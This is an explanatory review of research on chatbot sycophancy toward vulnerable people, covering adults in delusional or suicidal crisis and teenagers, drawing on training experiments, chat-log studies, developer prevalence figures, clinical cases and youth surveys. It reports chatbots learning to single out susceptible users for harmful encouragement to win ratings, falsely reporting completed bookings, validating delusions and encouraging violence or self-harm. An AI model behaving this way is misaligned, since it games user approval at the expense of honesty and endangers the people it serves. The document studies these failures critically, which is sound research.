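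In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Treating all users the same way would displease one group or the other, so the highest score went to a chatbot that could tell them apart.

The models learned to encourage susceptible users even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. They identified these users from cues in their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change because they rarely contained the cues that triggered it.

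Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in others. In a booking task, filtering stopped a model from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such targeting, but not how often it does, because the users were simulated and the researchers had built the harmful preference into some of them. Training on the ratings of paid annotators is also less likely to produce it, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

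Later work on real ratings found a weaker and less uniform preference for validation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the preferred answer was more validating than its rival in 28.4% of pairs and less validating in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right.

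The exceptions matter for people who bring personal problems to a chatbot. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap in favour of validation rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the preference was slightly for less validation. Across the datasets, the preference for validation was also stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement. A developer who trains a model on public votes could therefore reward it most for validating the people who are hardest to correct.

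Automated judges used in training can add to this pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a version trained with rules that played those values down. However, the researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they chose values at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

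Li and colleagues found that ordinary commercial models gave softer judgments after a single line about loneliness, so models don't need to learn manipulation to treat vulnerable users differently. But none of the evidence here repeats the finding that models learn to single out a susceptible minority.

### Softening as a form of care

One could argue that models should be gentler with a lonely person. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users defended the chatbot's affirmation as a legitimate therapeutic technique, while others worried that it could validate harmful thoughts. Someone who has just been through a break-up may need comfort before criticism, and a good friend might wait a day before raising that person's part in it.

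This argument is persuasive about tone but much less so about whether the assistant should tell users they did something wrong. The assistant could kindly tell the sad juror, "I'm sorry things have been hard. You should have told the judge you knew him, and his lawyer needs to know now." This is as sympathetic as the reply that called the juror's satisfaction understandable, but it also tells the juror what went wrong. Another person is serving 18 years, and leaving out the criticism would not ease the juror's sadness any more than the first sentence already does.

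Li and colleagues scored the verdict separately from politeness and empathy, so a gentler tone alone can't explain their results. Models expressed more empathy with every mood the researchers tested. Replies that disagreed with the user were often fairly empathetic, so models can combine sympathy with disagreement, although the most emotional replies tended to take no stance.

An assistant can also hedge without giving in to the user. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives credit for phrases that soften a claim, such as "I think" and "in some cases", but not for telling the user "you're completely right". Training can use the same distinction. Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the task, with firm replies to sycophancy prompts and warm ones to requests for emotional support. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, which still left over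 90% of its answers sycophantic.

An assistant's tone cannot always be separated from its verdict. Keough describes a Gemini reply that responded to an insecure user's unprovable claim with extravagant praise and probably reinforced a delusion. An automated check passed the reply because the model had not endorsed anything harmful. Such praise implies a judgment, so keeping the verdict fixed would not make every warm tone safe.

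The argument for care also depends on what happens to people afterwards, which these experiments did not measure. Li and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues scored models' answers without showing them to lonely or grieving people. A vague, kind reply might give someone the confidence to ask a harder question the next day, or be the last advice they get before acting. The three-week study of ordinary adults can't settle this, because its chatbots followed the same instructions whether or not the user was lonely.

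## People in delusional or suicidal crisis

For someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide, an agreeable answer can do far more harm than delaying an apology. Such a person may also be less able to question what an assistant tells them. A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence does not change. Psychosis is broader and can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists often write of "AI psychosis" when a chatbot seems to have reinforced a delusion, even if no doctor has diagnosed psychosis.

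### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

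The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

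Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores two points lower than a candid one on the main signal but three points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores one point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores half a point higher.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem before launch partly because its tests relied on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, though the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

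OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI also said that the update raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It gave no estimate of how many users in distress had received harmful replies.

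The faulty version was available for less than a week, so it can't account for delusions that grew over months of conversation. Many of those conversations were with other versions of GPT-4o.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people. Some answered a call for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Of the chats whose model they could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, both since replaced.

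About half the logs involved a supposed scientific discovery, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. A chatbot's mistaken physics convinced one user that they had invented a way to see the future, and they decided to notify space agencies. Another user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well the message fitted each definition. The researchers counted only scores above a cut-off, which they set higher for sensitive topics such as self-harm.

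The paper reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although one of its chart captions gives the share as more than 70%. On average across participants, 65% of chatbot messages contained praise or encouragement, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 36.3% restated what the user had said.

Not all of this is sycophancy, since restating someone's words is often just a way to show understanding, and encouragement can be deserved. Gemini also applied some labels too freely. In a small check, most human raters agreed with the label for 15 of the 18 messages Gemini had marked as encouraging, but for only 4 of the 13 it had marked as giving the user grand significance.

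Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot gave each type of response within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
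| Encouraged or helped with the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 17% as the share of violent messages that drew encouragement, but that figure may be the share that drew discouragement. The percentages are also fragile because only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. Human raters checked ten replies that Gemini had labelled as helping with self-harm and agreed with three of the labels. The result for violence was the same. The true rates of encouragement may therefore be much lower.

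Some of the chatbots' failures are clear from the messages alone. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

A sample of users chosen because they were harmed can show that such failures happen and what they look like, but not how common they are. It also can't show that the chatbots flattered these users more than others, since GPT-4o may have encouraged ordinary users just as often. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same definitions to equally long logs from people who came to no harm.

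### Who drives the delusion

A companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used the logs to examine whether the user or the chatbot keeps a delusion going. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. In this model, each earlier delusional message makes another more likely, and the effect fades as the conversation continues.

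The model predicted users' messages significantly better when it accounted for what the chatbot had said. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, with the effect losing half its strength in about half a turn. Chatbots influenced users less strongly, but the effect lasted nearly twice as long.

Over whole conversations, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, which for a typical chatbot in the sample would raise the chance from about 7% to 19%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start an episode and chatbots tend to sustain it. If so, chatbots may need to be able to retract what they have already said, as well as agree less with their users.

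These results are correlations, which are weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would provide. A long conversation about faster-than-light travel will contain many delusional messages from both sides, whether or not either is influencing the other. The labelling may also have exaggerated the effect, because the labelling model was given the three previous messages along with each one it labelled, and a delusional message among them could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional too.

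### How a rational user could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show mathematically that a user who is neither ill nor careless in their thinking can enter a delusional spiral, in which the user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step. In their simulation, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided, giving this a 50% probability. Each round of conversation has four steps.

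1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may make it up.
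4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot flatters in a share π of its replies and is impartial in the rest.

Each reply that supports the false belief multiplies its odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. The user's confidence in the belief therefore depends only on the number of supporting replies minus the number of opposing ones.

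| Supporting replies minus opposing replies | User's belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

A sycophantic chatbot creates a feedback loop. After one supporting reply, the user is more likely to voice the false belief again, which makes another supporting reply more likely. No single reply is very persuasive, but once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12, the user is more than 99% certain of the false belief.

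Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π), and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, where no real evidence reaches the user and her early remarks determine which belief she adopts. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled fewer users, so in this model flattery does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

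#### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first tested a chatbot that flatters but never says anything false. It caused fewer spirals, but the rate still rose with π because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful one does so whenever at least one of its two facts supports her, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact that suggests they are dangerous only if both of its facts do, which is 16% of the time (0.4²).

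If b is her current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply strengthens it is:

0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b)

This exceeds one half once b is above about 0.71. With such a chatbot, a user who is 80% sure of the falsehood tends to become surer, while one who is 50% sure tends to return to the truth. This tipping point follows from Chandra and colleagues' settings, though they do not calculate it. The tipping point is a reason to expect flattery to do more harm to people who already lean towards a delusion, even if they reason as well as anyone else.

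The second remedy was to tell users that the chatbot might flatter them. They had to work out from its replies how often it did so. Far fewer of them spiralled, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the rate of spiralling fell again because constant flattery is easy to notice.

Combining the two remedies still left some risk. A flattering assistant limited to true statements misled informed users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Warnings had limited benefit, as in the earlier experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, where a warning banner did little.

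The model leaves out much of what protects or endangers real people. Its simulated user never talks to a friend or a doctor, and she treats every reply as new evidence. She would also give up her false belief given enough contrary evidence, whereas a clinical delusion resists evidence. The simulations therefore show that flattery could be enough to produce a false conviction, but not that it caused any particular person's illness.

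### Incidents involving adults

The public evidence about individual cases comes from news reports based on transcripts, claims in lawsuits, and doctors' case reports.

*The New York Times* examined the chats in two of the best-known cases. As Chandra and colleagues recount, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he increased his drug use and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattery, but their delusions continued to worsen.

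Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* ("AI-associated psychosis"), summarises a case that *The Wall Street Journal* reported. A 56-year-old man in Connecticut used ChatGPT in unremarkable ways at first, but within a few months his messages became increasingly delusional. When he said that he felt watched, ChatGPT told him he was right. A psychiatrist who read the chats described a typical course of psychosis, with beliefs about persecution and religion. The man had a history of harmful drinking and had previously attempted suicide. The chats are good evidence of what ChatGPT told him, but they can't show how his illness would have developed if he hadn't used it.

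Lawsuits make more serious claims, which are one side's account until a court tests them. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Chandra and colleagues cite news reports from the same year that linked delusional spirals to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases. These are cases in which someone suspected a connection, so they don't establish that chatbots caused the deaths. The next section covers some of the best-known lawsuits, which concern teenagers.

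In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They treated flattery as a safety problem in its own right, alongside the delusions it may encourage. Their letter was not a court's finding that any company had broken the law.

Doctors' reports give more medical detail, though each concerns only one patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats suggest that the chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He was diagnosed with a manic episode brought on by drugs, so the chatbot was not the main cause, but patients may be harder to treat if a chatbot contradicts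 their doctors.

In another case, the illness clearly came before heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot could not have caused the original illness, but it might have slowed his recovery. His growing use of it could equally have been a symptom of an illness that the medication wasn't controlling.

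### How common these conversations are

Two developers have published estimates based on ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of a crisis in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

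| What the developer counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| ChatGPT users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to it | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% of conversations |
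| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Claude conversations with signs that such distortion had happened | 0.048% of conversations |

The OpenAI figures count people and the Claude figures count conversations, so they are not comparable. OpenAI's estimated shares are small, but they would imply about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

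#### What OpenAI's figures mean

OpenAI's figures count users who appear to be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and some may have received good advice. The figures are also uncertain because even an accurate detector of a rare condition flags many people who don't have it. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and the detector finds four of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, that adds about three people. The total is then seven in 10,000, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%.

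OpenAI published these estimates with an update to GPT-5 that it had developed with mental health experts. On a test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated grading found that 92% of the new version's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 27% for the August 2025 version. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose the test cases to provoke failures, so bad replies are less common in ordinary use than these scores imply. Clinicians also rated replies and, compared with GPT-4o, found 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and similar problems and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. They agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, which suggests that experts often disagree about the right reply.

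Mehta and colleagues note that simply contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. OpenAI gives an example of a better approach, in which a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, offers ways to calm down, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. The reply is still as candid about the facts as a blunt denial would be, because ChatGPT also tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this.

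#### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. A conversation had severe potential to distort reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. Signs that distortion had happened included users acting on false beliefs. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048% with signs of distortion is not a subset of the 0.076% with severe potential.

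Claude most often distorted users' views by validating what they already believed. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' theories became more elaborate. About 60% of the conversations in the study were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since been replaced.

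Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had moderate or severe potential for harm, which here includes users handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when the user was more vulnerable. The collected incidents and Moore and colleagues' logs don't allow this kind of comparison between groups.

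But the same Claude model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same conversation. A message about being followed by secret agents could raise both ratings, even if Claude had treated that user like anyone else. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because vulnerable users may bring different problems. It makes greater harm to vulnerable people more plausible, but a stronger test would measure vulnerability before the conversation began.

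In a separate analysis of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to its training for the April 2025 update.

### Whether chatbots cause the illness

Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot can cause psychosis, make it worse, or merely become part of an illness that was already developing. If the chatbot is a cause, the person would have stayed well without it. If it only makes the illness worse, the person would still have fallen ill, but less severely or for less time. If it merely becomes part of the illness, the delusion would have followed the same course but centred on another subject.

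Mehta and colleagues note that television and radio have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Unlike television and radio, chatbots respond to the user, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) presents them as active partners that help build a delusion. It argues that the result is a psychosis-like syndrome with a distinct cause. Its case depends largely on theory and individual case reports, and it calls for studies to establish causality.

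*Characterizing the spiral* (2026), another, more cautious review, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person was already ill or was psychotic at all.

An intermediate view is that chatbots act on an existing vulnerability. Hudon and Stip (*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, 2025) apply the stress-vulnerability model, in which people fall ill when stress acts on a predisposition. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, 2026) propose a mechanism, which they describe as provisional, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Both accounts imply that the same flattery would harm some people much more than others.

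Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026 (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, *JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026). They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI.

Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of these patients, about one in 7,700 of everyone whose records the researchers searched. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes. The researchers then judged what part the chatbot had played in the first 28 cases.

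| Chatbot's apparent role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Developed a harmful story together with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

These judgements favour the view that chatbots usually worsen an illness, but the researchers based them on clinicians' notes, without access to the chats. Their rating system had no clinical validation, and they say the study cannot establish causation.

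Chatbots seemed to have worsened psychosis in 28 patients, 17 of whom (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. By comparison, 3 of the 17 users who seemed unharmed (18%) and 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use (29%) were in their first episode. Both differences were statistically significant. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to harmful chatbot conversations in the early phase of psychosis.

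Of the 28 patients with a first psychotic episode, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment. A warning limited to people with diagnosed psychosis would therefore miss many of those at risk, as would one that assumed they had all been well before.

The difference could also come from how doctors take notes. A doctor who meets a patient with new psychosis looks for a recent trigger and may ask about chatbots, while a doctor who has treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years may not. This also makes the number of cases uncertain, because the search could only find patients whose clinicians had written about AI. Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, although they say the two converge. They counted apparent harm from a chatbot, while OpenAI counted possible signs of crisis whatever the cause.

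The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known for sycophancy. But chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were probably growing over the same period. Bergson and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. If that improvement carries over to real patients, cases from the GPT-4o period may overstate the danger of newer models.

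An experiment that exposed people to months of delusional flattery would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues say. Bergson and colleagues instead recommend studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Such studies could show whether symptoms worsen before or after a chatbot starts to agree with a delusion. They could also compare patients whose chatbots agreed with their delusions to patients whose chatbots did not.

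## Teenagers and children

Families of teenagers who died brought several of the best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies. These cases can't show whether flattery affects minors more than adults, and few studies have tested this directly. Researchers have much better evidence on how many young people turn to chatbots for advice or company.

### How many minors use chatbots for advice or company

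The largest recent survey is an international one by Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, so many of them were adults (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Three US surveys cover only minors. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 school pupils (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,211 children (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

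| Survey | Ages | What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 16 countries, published November 2026 | 15–22 | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| JED Foundation, US, published October 2026 | 9–17 | Used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media, US, published October 2026 | 9–17 | Used AI in their free time | 65% |
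| Pew, US, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| Pew | 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |

Question wording probably explains much of the gap between Pew's 12% and JED's two-thirds. NPR quotes a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he and his grades would be OK. He used a chatbot while anxious but might not call that emotional support. The surveys were also about a year apart, and use may have grown in between.

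His question is an easy one to answer with flattery. ChatGPT cannot know how he will do, and the answer he wants is yes.

Many children start using chatbots before 13, the minimum age for the most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. But only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and only 4% of all respondents named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without.

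A minority may be much more attached. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Adults also use chatbots for support. In February 2026, about one in five US adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). That is more than the 12% of teenagers in Pew's earlier survey, although the question for teenagers also mentioned advice and the surveys were months apart.

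Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who treated AI as a friend. The JED Foundation found poorer mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, among pupils who used AI when distressed. Neither survey can show whether the AI use or the problems came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest both that unhappy children seek out AI and that AI may make things worse. Neither survey measured how much the chatbots flattered users.

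### Why teenagers might be more susceptible

Psychologists have good evidence that other people's opinions sway adolescents more than they sway adults. In a 2015 study, Lisa Knoll, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate the risk of everyday situations. The visitors then saw a rating that supposedly came from either teenagers or adults, and rated the situation again. People of all ages moved their ratings towards the one they had seen, but the younger they were, the further they moved them.

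The museum study tested directly whether the influence of other people's ratings varies with age. Participants aged 12 to 14 were the only age group to give more weight to teenagers' ratings than to adults'. If a chatbot that talks like a friend seems to them more like another teenager than like a teacher, its approval may count for more. This is an inference, since the ratings in the study did not come from a chatbot.

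The presence of peers can also make teenagers take more risks. In an experiment published in 2005, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with two others of their own age. Playing with others increased risk-taking more among adolescents than among adults over 24. A chatbot could plausibly act as a similar audience when a 15-year-old describes a dare, though the teenager does not have to face it at school as they would a peer.

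Age may also affect what a child thinks a chatbot is. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite earlier work that found younger adolescents more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots. A child who believes an assistant likes her has less reason to discount its praise. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model of financial advice, she would be a naive user, who takes a slanted answer at face value.

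These arguments mostly concern *m*, the chance that an endorsement tips the decision. Other terms in the formula for expected harm may be lower for children. A 13-year-old cannot sign away a house or move a pension, and parents and teachers catch some bad plans before they do damage. The loss is greatest where a child can act alone and nobody can undo the result, which is why suicide and self-harm dominate the debate.

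### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can safely test how chatbots respond to minors by posing as fictional ones. In a study published in 2025, Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, played three fictional teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots. He presented each bot with six harmful or unwise proposals, such as a troubled girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The bots endorsed the proposals in 19 of 60 cases. Four of the ten bots endorsed at least half of the proposals, and none opposed all of them.

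This study comes close to measuring social sycophancy towards teenagers, but it has no adult comparison, so the bots might have endorsed the same proposals from a 40-year-old. The sample is also small, with ten bots and six proposals, and companies can change such products within weeks.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in August 2025. Its researchers opened accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent their 60 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT's model through the API, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Press reports often wrongly attributed that percentage to the teenage accounts. Most of the harmful replies gave dangerous information, which a model can do without flattering the user.

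Researchers could easily test whether models flatter minors more than adults. They could send a model the same plan, changing only the user's stated age, say from 14 to 24 to 44, and compare how often the model endorsed it. This would measure *a* for each age group, but not how real teenagers react to the answers.

### The style young adolescents prefer

Kim and colleagues asked children about chatbots that differed in warmth, not sycophancy. They recruited 284 US children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed them two conversations written with GPT-4.5, an older model. In both, a pupil complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot spoke like a friend, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". The "transparent" one was kind but more impersonal, and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

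| Children's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Likeness to a human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

More children preferred the relational style than the transparent one, while parents were more likely than their children to choose the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful. Their published averages don't fit that conclusion well, because the gap in helpfulness is wider than the gap in trust, and they do count the trust gap as a difference.

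Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. This suggests that the children with the fewest people to correct a chatbot may be the most drawn to a friendly one. But the finding is only about their preferences. The study did not test whether the relational chatbot changed what these children believed or did, or whether it affected them more than other children.

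The two conversations differed in content as well as tone. The transparent chatbot suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, which gave the pupil a kinder explanation of what had happened. The relational chatbot offered no such explanation, and when the pupil said that the others didn't seem to care, it replied "But I care". It also told the pupil "Your ideas matter so much" without having heard any of them. So some of what the children liked may have been unearned validation and the one-sided view of a quarrel that Cheng and colleagues observed in flattering chatbots.

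The comparison with parents doesn't show that adolescents are more susceptible than adults, because parents chose a chatbot for their child and might have preferred the friendly one for themselves. The sample was also unusual, since 58% of the children had used an AI companion app. All the children judged a conversation presented as someone else's.

### Why a trial with minors is difficult

The trials of flattery in personal conflicts, debugging and decisions about money recruited adults, and repeating them with minors raises ethical problems. US federal rules on research with children normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. If a study carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, an ethics board can approve it only in narrow circumstances. Flattering a distressed 14-year-old for an experiment would be hard to justify under those rules.

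Requiring parental permission can also distort the sample. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because of trouble at home may not want a parent to read a consent form about it, and the parents who agree may be those with the least to worry about. Researchers who hide the purpose of a study must explain it afterwards, and a child who learns that the praise wasn't real may be upset.

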